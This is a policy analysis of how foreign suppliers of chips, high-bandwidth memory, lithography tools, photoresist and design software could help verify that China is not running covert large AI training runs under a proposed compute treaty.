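The press published two accounts of how the US government found out. Reuters, in a report carried by The Japan Times, said that TechInsights told TSMC about the die before publishing anything, which prompted TSMC to notify the Commerce Department in early October 2024. The Financial Times' *TSMC says it alerted US to potential violation* reported that TSMC raised the alarm itself after receiving an order for a chip that resembled the 910B. According to TrendForce's summary of that report, TSMC took up the matter with both the customer and the department.

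The dates do not show which account is correct. The technology site The Information had reported on a Commerce investigation a few days before either account appeared, and Fortune (2024) carried TSMC's response on 18 October. TSMC had probably told the department by then. A source cited in the Taipei Times said American officials met TSMC's executives in mid-October without discussing TechInsights' findings. That is odd if TSMC had already reported them, although the source said the meeting was about wider supply-chain questions.

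The stronger evidence comes from TSMC itself, which told shareholders in its 2024 annual report that it had notified the American and Taiwanese authorities in October that a chip it had manufactured for a customer might have reached a restricted company. That describes finished chips ending up with the wrong company, which fits the teardown better than a suspicious new order. Both accounts could still be partly true if TSMC looked again at Sophgo's orders after hearing from TechInsights. Either way, TSMC had already made a large number of the dies.

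TSMC might have noticed sooner. Pao, a journalist at Asia Times, pointed out that TSMC had worked on the similar Ascend 910 and would have to explain why an order from another Chinese company raised no concern. Heim thought that the design, plainly meant for AI, was reason enough for TSMC not to make the chip for a company based in China. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) reports TSMC's defence that a contract manufacturer has a limited view of who finally uses its chips. That is true once a chip leaves the foundry, but the foundry has the design file from the start. A treaty could require foundries to compare each new order with the designs of chips they have already made for restricted customers.

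### What a supplier gains by confessing

TSMC is closer to being independent than any Chinese company in the chain. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of it, but Beijing cannot appoint or dismiss its managers. TSMC itself faced a penalty, and losing access to American equipment would have hurt it far more. By comparison, the $500 million of wafers was less than 1% of its 2024 sales.

Even so, it may have reported only when exposure was certain. In the invented example of the company weighing a secret contract, silence was worth 30 minus the expected penalty. If a teardown is about to be published, the expected penalty is the full 100 and silence is worth −70, so the company would report even for a small reduction in the penalty. The authorities would gain little from that report, because they could soon read about the violation anyway. PICC's confession in Zhejiang had the same weakness.

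Two later settlements over sales to SMIC suggest that American export law already rewards earlier confessions, though unevenly. The Shanghai affiliate of Exyte, a German engineering company, arranged for about $2.8 million of equipment to reach SMIC without a licence. Exyte found and reported the violations. In January 2026 it agreed to pay $1.5 million, about half the value of the goods, and its disclosure influenced the outcome, according to Mondaq's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC*. A month later the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over 56 shipments to SMIC, according to Novruz (2026), *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*. This was twice the value of the goods and the legal maximum.

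The comparison is rough, because Exyte's parts were ordinary industrial goods and Applied Materials had shipped specialised chipmaking machines. Confession also does not explain the size of every fine. The disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for more than $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, a lower rate than Exyte's. Exyte's case shows that a foreign company with an office in Shanghai may report its dealings with SMIC before anyone else finds them, but Exyte was admitting to a small paperwork failure and had no Chinese state secret to reveal.

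TechInsights, which had no part in the violation and no penalty to avoid, was the first to expose the Huawei dies. China's commerce ministry has since put it on the Unreliable Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations, for its reporting on the case. TechInsights could examine a processor because Huawei's processors were on sale. A government could instead keep the processors inside its own data centres for a covert run. If SMIC had made their dies, even a successful teardown would lead to no foreign foundry to question.

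## High-bandwidth memory: foreign stockpiles and domestic supply

An accelerator can calculate only as fast as data reaches its logic die. A large model's weights do not fit on the die, so the chip has to fetch them repeatedly from memory and often write results back. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds this up by connecting the logic die to stacks of DRAM, the working memory found in any computer, through thousands of tiny wires. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can read 4 terabytes a second from its memory, so it could read all 144 gigabytes in 36 milliseconds. The 950PR has the same logic dies but slower memory, and would need 80 milliseconds to read its 128 gigabytes.

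Slow memory hurts a chip's performance more when a trained model writes an answer than when it reads a user's request, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for every word fragment it writes. Reading involves many calculations on each byte fetched, so the 950PR performs well at it. Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed the 950PR around reading requests because it could not get enough HBM. The 950DT is meant for developing models, so it matters more to a covert training run.

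### Why HBM limits Chinese output

To build a stack, a manufacturer etches vertical channels through each DRAM chip, fills them with metal, grinds the chip down to a few hundredths of a millimetre and joins the layers so that the channels line up. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack, so if each layer succeeds with probability *p*, a stack of *n* layers works with probability *p*^*n*.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is still learning to make advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E, which brings in most of the industry's HBM revenue, meets the specification, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If these yields are for eight-layer stacks and layers fail independently, CXMT gets each layer right about 84% of the time and SK Hynix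 about 96%. At the same per-layer rates, yields for twelve-layer stacks would fall to about 12.5% at CXMT and 59% at SK Hynix.

The HBM shortage limits how many accelerators Huawei can finish. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a September 2025 analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that China could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all its advanced logic dies, but about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. It also points out that during trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its HBM controls, but not for more access to TSMC or lithography machines. Prices suggest that the shortage has continued. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* put the price of the 950DT at more than 250,000 yuan a card in September 2026, up 20% to 50% in two months.

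### The memory in Huawei's 2026 accelerators

Epoch AI reached its figure of 1.5 million Ascend processors for 2026 by adding up the memory that Huawei could obtain from each source.

| Source of memory | Processor | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
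| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

About a third of the processors, 510,000, therefore need foreign HBM, or two-thirds if the 950PRs are excluded. These 510,000 provide about 43% of the total computing power, because Epoch AI counts a 910C as roughly 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as only half of one.

These figures are uncertain. The 750,000 is a reported plan. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as HBM, but Epoch AI doubts this because a photograph said to show the chip has memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 more in the second half to reach 1.5 million.

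The smuggling estimate is the weakest, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Analysts allege that two distributors of Samsung chips, CoAsia and Faraday, sold restricted HBM to China. Both publish their monthly revenue, so Epoch AI treated any sales above the usual level as smuggled memory and assumed a price of $15 a gigabyte. At that price, one of the 24-gigabyte stacks in a 950DT costs $360. A Shenzhen broker has since put the price of a unit of HBM3E at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If the distributors' prices rose too, the same revenue would represent far fewer stacks. The true figure could also be higher, because other smuggling may not appear in any company's accounts.

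### The stockpile

The United States announced its controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung used the gap to sell more stacks to China. According to Patel and colleagues, it had sold 11.4 million there directly by the time the controls took effect, 7 million of them in that last month. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million. Samsung had struggled to win orders from Western accelerator makers, and its Chinese customers passed the stacks on to Huawei. Bloomberg reported that the teardowns of the 910C that revealed TSMC's dies also revealed memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

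Epoch AI estimates how much of this stockpile was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and that a fifth of processors fail in packaging, which also destroys their memory. A 910C holds eight stacks, so each working one uses up ten. Huawei's earlier production of 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs would have consumed 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 was used in place of some of the stockpile, which left enough for another 150,000 and brings the total to the 430,000 in the table.

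The result depends heavily on Huawei's share. Huawei could make 410,000 910Cs from the original stockpile if it received 90% of the stacks, but only 150,000 if it received 70%. Outsiders have also misjudged when the stockpile would run out. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the last of it in 2026. In late November, World Journal's *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠* described China's foreign supplies as dwindling.

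### CXMT, XMC and the unnamed maker

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on Chinese factories, which seem to be running late. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* said CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. But the sources in the later report on CXMT's yields expected limited production to start only around the end of the year, and said the chips performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published in late November, found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. CXMT has sent Huawei samples of HBM3, but its HBM stacking plant in Shanghai is not due to be ready until the end of 2026.

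XMC, a foundry in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that it produces anything. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. If so, about 28,000 of the 240,000 processors with Chinese memory depend on XMC. Epoch AI also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a processor, so CXMT's output at the end of 2026 can only go into processors finished in 2027. The 240,000 may therefore be closer to the number Huawei will have by the middle of 2027 than to the number it has now.

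Huawei has no memory factory and has not said who makes the memory it sells under its own brands, HiBL in the 950PR and HiZQ in the 950DT. Its engineers will present a new HBM design at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027, with five layers bonded as whole wafers and twice as many data connections as the latest standard, HBM4. unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) notes that neither the manufacturer nor the yield is public, and that nobody knows whether the design can go into mass production. Bonding whole wafers requires very precise alignment and flat surfaces. Huawei's next flagship, the 960DT, is due in early 2027 and reportedly still needs a lot of Korean memory. It holds up to 288 gigabytes, as much as three of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate.

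CXMT would know more about a secret expansion than most Chinese suppliers, because it sees how many stacks Huawei orders. Its new shareholders could also lose a great deal if sanctions were threatened, because CXMT, unlike SMIC, was not on the US Entity List in September 2025. Government money helped it enter the industry in 2016 and the state's Big Fund later invested $2 billion, but The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) reports that it raised 66.6 billion yuan ($10 billion) from a share sale in Shanghai in July 2026.

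But CXMT's factories and managers are in China, so it fails the test of retaliation as clearly as SMIC does. Public shareholders do not guarantee disclosure either. Tom's Hardware found no HBM project in the share sale prospectus, although CXMT was reportedly working with Huawei on one. The project may have been too small to list, but a treaty inspector who relied on company filings would have missed it.

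### Old sales and current ones

Samsung contributed more to Huawei's memory supply than any other foreign company, but it is a much weaker informer than that suggests because it delivered everything in 2024 and has no current transaction to report. A supplier that delivers every month can notice a sudden rise in orders, ask what it is for and threaten to stop. Samsung would also have no reason to know of a covert run that began two years later, so it does not meet the definition of an independent party.

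A leniency offer would have little effect on Samsung, which took no part in the breach and so faces no penalty under the treaty. Samsung sold the stacks before the new controls took effect, but older American rules restricted sales to Huawei, and it might prefer not to discuss what it knew about its customers' customers. The treaty's members could promise not to prosecute those sales in exchange for the records, which Samsung would provide as a witness to China's capacity.

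Samsung's records would still be useful. They should list the buyers, the dates and the exact number of stacks, which outsiders have only estimated. A 10% error in the estimate of 13 million would be 1.3 million stacks, enough for 130,000 910Cs. The industry's HBM standard also provides for an electronic ID in each stack that gives its maker, week of manufacture and serial number. Inspectors could read these IDs in the accelerators at declared data centres and ask Samsung which of the stacks it sold were missing.

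A government could claim that missing memory stacks were scrapped. If a fifth of the stacks end up as scrap, as Epoch AI assumes, China would have lost about 2.6 million of the 13 million. Overstating that loss by one percentage point could hide 130,000 stacks, enough for about 16,000 working 910Cs. A covert run with the computing power of 5,000 H100s needs about 6,300 910Cs. Inspectors could insist on seeing the scrap, but only if China had kept it.

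No foreign maker could say where the remaining stacks are, whether they still work or what they are used for. SK Hynix may know even less than Samsung, because it says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020 and its memory probably reached the 910C through other companies. The published teardown findings do not point to Micron, which may have no sales to disclose. None of the three sees any of CXMT's production.

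Smuggling involves current transactions, and some of the people who know about them live outside China. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays The Information's account of one route. American rules ban exports of HBM on its own but restrict a packaged chip according to its processor. One smuggler therefore designs processors too weak for data-centre use, and packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops there melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack on the way. The account relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, and both Korean companies say they obey the export rules.

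A packaging firm in Taiwan that puts expensive memory on a worthless processor has good reason to suspect that something is wrong. It could report safely unless it depends on Chinese customers, and it could check its orders to see whether demand had jumped since a treaty took effect. But it would be admitting that it broke export rules, and it could not provide information about training. A treaty body alone could not protect the firm, so American or Taiwanese prosecutors would have to honour any amnesty. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own memory, which means more people know about the trade but each knows about a smaller share of it.

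### A training run on Chinese memory alone

Suppose that no foreign company supplied anything more and that China pooled the 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM for one run. Each 950DT is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If the run achieved 35% of that, the pool would perform

240,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second

At this speed, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the draft treaty's limit, would take about 69 days, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP about 138 days.

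Several things would make training slower. The 35% is an assumption, and at 20% the smaller run would take 121 days. Developers also do much of their training in 16-bit numbers, a format in which an H100 is only half as fast. If the same is true of the 950DT, the times double. Huawei's largest planned system of 950-series chips joins 8,192 of them, so the run would have to spread across about 29 systems, and exchanging data between distant processors leaves some of them waiting. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, and attempts to train large models on Ascend chips have run into trouble.

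The processors would also arrive gradually. The 950DT is due only in the last quarter of 2026. If the 240,000 came evenly over six months and each joined the run on arrival, the smaller run would finish after about 157 days. Other customers want them too. The Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek has announced plans for 160,000 Ascend chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and the Korean news site OhmyNews identifies them as 950DTs. If DeepSeek received that many from the pool, the run would take about 207 days on the rest. A government could order DeepSeek to wait, but DeepSeek's engineers would then know that the chips had gone somewhere else.

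Smaller runs avoid most of these problems. The table uses the same assumptions for a hundredth and a tenth of the pool.

| 950DTs used | 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 14 days | 138 days | 19 years |
| 24,000 | 1.4 days | 14 days | 1.9 years |
| 240,000 | 3.3 hours | 1.4 days | 69 days |

Foreign suppliers of HBM therefore affect the size of a possible breach much more than whether one can happen. Without their memory, Huawei would lose two-thirds of the 2026 processors that use HBM, and a government training a model near the frontier would need most of the rest. It would have to take those processors from paying customers, and a report of large foreign purchases might reveal what it was doing. But a run ten times over the draft treaty's limit needs only 2,400 processors. Even if Chinese factories supplied only a tenth of the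 HBM that Epoch AI expects, such a run would use just a tenth of the processors made with it. China also has hundreds of thousands of older Ascends, which already contain all the memory they need.

The limit on size is also loosening. Epoch AI expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei could then produce close to a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM alone, about eight times the 2026 estimate. Foreign companies know most about Huawei's memory after the stockpile runs out and before that capacity arrives, a period that may last only a year or two.

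## Chipmaking machines, materials and design software

SMIC and CXMT make their chips in China, but largely on foreign machines, and a chip factory needs the makers of its machines for as long as it runs. A lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, needs a new gas chamber for its laser after a certain number of pulses. The plasma inside an etching machine slowly wears away nearby parts, which the factory replaces on a schedule. Engineers realign the optics, and the maker sends software that corrects small errors. The factory also uses up chemicals and silicon wafers every day.

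ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the world's lithography machines, is usually estimated to earn $1 billion to $1.5 billion from servicing machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. If the revenue is for one year and comes mostly from these machines, each brings in roughly $3 million to $4 million a year. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that copying a machine does not give the copier the skill to maintain it or the original maker's ties with suppliers.

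The makers of machines and chemicals therefore still deal regularly with Chinese factories, unlike Samsung, whose direct sales of memory ended in 2024.

### How much China makes itself

Chinese toolmakers supplied about 10% to 15% of their home market before the United States and its allies tightened export controls in 2022. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, but the broker Bernstein, cited by Hindustan Times, puts it at a little over a quarter in 2026. Neither figure separates the few advanced factories that make AI chips from the many that make simpler chips, and CSIS thinks the gains probably came mostly from the latter.

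Chinese suppliers' share also varies widely between links in the supply chain. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) puts their share of the photoresist (light-sensitive coating) that immersion machines need at under 1%. China's state news agency Xinhua reported in April 2025 that three foreign companies held more than 70% of the Chinese market for chip design software.

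| Link | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese substitutes | Chinese share of the home market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Aishengna | Close to zero |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC | About 40% (CSIS) |
| Inspection | KLA | Skyverse | No agreed figure |
| Immersion photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Red Avenue, Nata | Under 1% (James) |
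| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco | National Silicon Industry Group | No agreed figure |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Empyrean | Under 30% (Xinhua) |

Deposition machines lay thin films of material on a wafer, and etching machines remove the parts that the circuit does not need. *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (Electronics360, 2026) quotes the analyst firm TrendForce as finding that Chinese toolmakers had made the most progress in etching, deposition and cleaning. That list does not include inspection machines, which find defects and measure patterns. The Chinese toolmaker Naura reportedly makes 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre chips, which are several generations older than SMIC's AI dies.

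Chinese authorities now license construction of a new chip factory only if its plans include a minimum proportion of domestic equipment, according to TrendForce. Chinese chipmakers have also been redesigning their production lines to avoid American machines. CSIS found in 2025 that American toolmakers' sales to China were still growing in many cases, though more slowly than they would have otherwise.

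### Immersion lithography and Aishengna

An immersion machine shines ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a thin layer of water onto the wafer. The water lets the lens focus the light at steeper angles, which makes finer patterns possible. The limit for a single exposure is

half-pitch = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines, the numerical aperture measures how steep the angles are, and *k* cannot fall below 0.25. The best immersion machines have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so they cannot print lines closer than about 71 nanometres apart in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and with a numerical aperture of 0.33 the limit is about 20 nanometres. The closest lines in TSMC's first 7-nanometre process were about 40 nanometres apart. SMIC therefore has to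 expose the same layer several times, aligning each exposure with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. Misalignment is one reason for SMIC's poor yields, which industry insiders in the Hindustan Times article put at about 40%, half the usual figure.

SMIC makes chips mostly on ASML's machines. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* quoted a supply-chain executive who called local lithography tools "a blank spot". By July 2026, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company without a website, had started producing immersion DUV machines, according to a single unnamed source in Potkin's Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. The Information had reported a day earlier that the company, which it did not name, planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly twenty in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT among the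 customers.

Two state-owned shareholders, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust, founded Aishengna in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan ($1 billion). Potkin's source said the company had taken in teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's longest-established lithography company, and from the start-up Yuliangsheng. Yuliangsheng shares Aishengna's Shanghai address and is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker. The European Commission never decided whether firms under local governments belong to the same economic unit as those under Beijing, but the question hardly arises here. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) relays a claim that experts at the level of the State Council, China's cabinet, are guiding the programme.

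Potkin's source called this mass production, which seems an overstatement. The same source said the machines needed further testing and were far from matching ASML's. DIGITIMES reported two days later that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that the 28-nanometre programme was entering factory trials. Analysts at JPMorgan Chase pointed out that a handful of machines is not evidence of good yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. SMIC had already begun testing a Yuliangsheng machine in September 2025, and *Semiconductors*, an overview by the German think tank MERICS, warned then that volume production can come years after such tests. James's article gives 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese scanner that can make 7-nanometre chips.

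The date is that late partly because of how forecasters estimate it. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* takes the date when China began and adds the time the technology originally took to mature. This is a sensible starting point, but it may overestimate how long China needs, because ASML had no finished machine to take apart.

A government planning a covert run also needs far less chipmaking capacity than a commercial foundry. Computing power equal to 5,000 H100s takes about 10,000 Ascend 950s, or 20,000 logic dies. At 30 good dies per wafer, the figure in TP Huang's example, that requires about 670 wafers. If each wafer needs 50 immersion exposures and a machine handles 250 wafers an hour, somewhat below the top speed of ASML's recent models, one machine would finish the work in less than six days. On the same assumptions, making all the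 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take fewer than two machines running all year, or perhaps three or four allowing for repairs. These exposure figures are guesses, and different layers need different machines. Even so, 340 machines provide a lot of spare capacity, and a factory that lost its supplier could strip some of them for parts to keep the best ones running.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

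Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography would let China print finer patterns with fewer exposures. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, which have more than 100,000 parts and cost $150 million to $400 million each, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole*. ASML has never delivered one to China.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory had finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine early that year. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had copied the company's design. The machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin, turning them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. It fills nearly a whole factory floor because the team, after failing to match the size of ASML's machine, made theirs many times larger to get more power. By December 2025,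 it was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip.

Most materials absorb EUV light, so EUV machines focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. The optics are the prototype's weakest part. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, which takes months to make them, and the Chinese team could not get optics of that quality. A state institute in Changchun joined the light source to an optical system, but Reuters' sources said the optics still needed much refinement. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, and the technology did not yield commercial chips until 2019.

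The team got foreign parts for the prototype by indirect routes. It salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others secondhand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through companies that hid the real buyer. It also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of this, and Nikon declined to comment. Banks regularly auction old chipmaking equipment, and an Alibaba auction site listed ASML machines as late as October 2025. There could therefore be many foreign sellers, but most would have little to report because they would not know who the buyer was or what they had helped to build.

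Little of what has been published since concerns the Shenzhen machine itself. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed to foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment. He gave no date, according to the Russian news report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) judged in June that China's EUV prototypes were most likely far from reliable. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* says that no primary source ever confirmed a March 2025 rumour that Huawei would use EUV for mass production in 2026.

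A separate start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair, also in the autumn of 2026. It claims that 90% of the components are Chinese, but doesn't say whether that is by number or by value. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away, with output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports that the company never switched the device on at the fair. ASML's commercial sources reached about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019, against the 15 watts Langdao claims. The real gap is wider, because Langdao seems to have measured its light at the plasma, while ASML measures what remains after a mirror has collected it. The company's other figures support this reading, since a 1,000-watt laser that turns a little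 over 2% of its energy into EUV light makes about 20 watts at the plasma.

Ahn Jin-ho, a professor at Hanyang University, told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that Beijing might be publicizing its EUV progress to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, a professor at Seoul National University, thought the reason was that state-funded projects had to show results to attract more money. Ahn also said that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had not yet heard of any factory using it in mass production. Experts in Jo's article doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. In the Reuters report, Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, was more confident that China would build one and thought only the timing was uncertain.

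These experts use "viable" to mean good enough to compete commercially, which a covert programme does not require. A machine that exposes 125 wafers an hour with a 250-watt source would expose seven or eight an hour with a 15-watt source, if speed fell in proportion to power. At that speed, the 670 wafers in the earlier example, which might need 15 EUV exposures each, would take about eight weeks. No factory could make money that way, but a government might not need a profit. However, China has no complete EUV machine that could run for eight weeks, and it does not need one for a breach of this size because SMIC can already make the dies with DUV.

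### Photoresist and wafers

Before each exposure, a factory coats the wafer with photoresist, which hardens or dissolves where the light strikes it. Japanese companies make nearly all the resist for immersion machines. Factories can't stockpile it for long because it keeps for only months. If the Japanese suppliers stopped delivering, China's advanced factories would run short well before their machines broke down. Wafers provide less leverage because they keep for years and Chinese companies already make them.

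Photoresist makers have regular, current information, they know which factory each delivery goes to, and their managers are in Japan. But a covert run would use very little resist. If each coating takes two millilitres, 670 wafers with 50 coatings each would use about 67 litres, a third of an oil drum. All of Huawei's 950 chips for 2026 would take about 7,100 litres, and the same factories also use resist for phone processors. A supplier might notice a new factory or a doubling of SMIC's advanced output, but it would have no chance of noticing an extra 67 litres.

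### Design software and the Cadence case

Engineers rely on software to place and connect the billions of transistors in a modern chip and to check the design against the foundry's rules. In May 2025 the US government restricted sales of this software to China. It lifted the restrictions in early July under a deal in which China eased some of its controls on rare earths and other minerals, according to Electronics360. Huawei had lost access to American suppliers earlier, through the US Entity List, and in 2023 it said that it had replaced foreign design tools for chips of 14 nanometres and above, with help from Chinese partners.

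Design software vendors know their customers well, since they help engineers fix problems and sometimes see parts of a design. But designers finish their work long before a chip goes on sale, and a government could fill a secret data centre with Ascend 950s without designing anything new.

Employees who know about an illegal sale can also hide it from the rest of the company, as happened at Cadence, an American design software company. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million and plead guilty to conspiring to break American export law. The US Justice Department said that Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary had supplied China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. The Commerce Department had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it believed that the university's supercomputers supported nuclear weapons work. The university's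 orders used the alias "Central South CAD Center". A few months after the listing, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The Chinese staff hid the real customer from other Cadence employees, including those responsible for checking exports.

Sales to the alias continued until 2020. The Commerce Department subpoenaed Cadence in 2021, so the case did not begin with a confession.

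Cadence's California headquarters meets the tests for an independent party fairly well. Beijing does not choose its managers, the United States punished the company heavily, and its senior staff are out of reach of Chinese police. But the people there who could safely have reported the sales did not know about them. Those who did know lived in China and stood to lose a sale by reporting. A covert run would give local staff much stronger reasons to keep quiet. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring foreign suppliers to have Chinese-reading staff outside China check each large Chinese order.

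### The rules on sales and servicing

American, Dutch and Japanese export rules determine which foreign companies still have staff and customers in China's advanced factories. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. It began requiring licences for ASML's best immersion DUV machines in 2023 and for two older immersion models in 2024. Its controls also cover spare parts and software for the restricted machines. Since July 2023, Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including Nikon's advanced immersion machines.

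The United States has the widest rules. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to send American equipment to advanced Chinese factories, and American citizens and residents have needed one to support those factories. American toolmakers withdrew engineers from several Chinese customers within days of the rules taking effect. Most American goods also need a licence for export to SMIC, which is on the Entity List.

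Gaps between these rules have let China buy many chipmaking machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that some advanced DUV machines were off limits to particular Chinese companies but legal to sell to others. ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024. According to IO+, China bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

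A bill called the MATCH Act would close many of these gaps. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress in April 2026 directs American officials to press allied governments to require licences for sales to listed Chinese facilities and for servicing equipment there, and to refuse those licences as a rule. It covers SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC, according to Tom's Hardware. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists deposition, etching and measurement tools as covered, along with lithography. If allies do not comply, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. The April version gave allies 150 days to comply, but in December Hindustan Times reported a deadline of eight months.

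The bill is not law as of early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the last senator whose approval it needed has agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Lawmakers have softened the servicing provision, so toolmakers would need American permission to maintain restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. The Dutch government and the European Commission want Congress to drop the bill. If it did end servicing, it would also remove foreign engineers who might one day report a treaty breach. A lithography expert who writes as Lithos Graphein expects the machines would then probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and extract the machines' data.

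### What a toolmaker could infer

An engineer who maintains a lithography machine can see how many wafers it has exposed and how worn its parts are. ASML could combine such records from all its Chinese customers to estimate China's advanced capacity and how fast it is growing. It would also know if a customer moved a machine to a site that China had not declared and still asked for service there. But customers guard their masks, so ASML does not usually know what the patterns on the wafers are for and, like SMIC's own staff, could not tell which dies were meant for a covert run.

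Inspectors could compare ASML's counts with the number of wafers that SMIC declares. This would catch a large secret production line but not a small diversion. If SMIC's advanced lines made 70,000 wafers a month, the 670 wafers for a covert run would be 0.08% of a year's output, far less than factories scrap. A government could also declare the right number of wafers and pass off some of the good dies as scrap, as it could with memory stacks.

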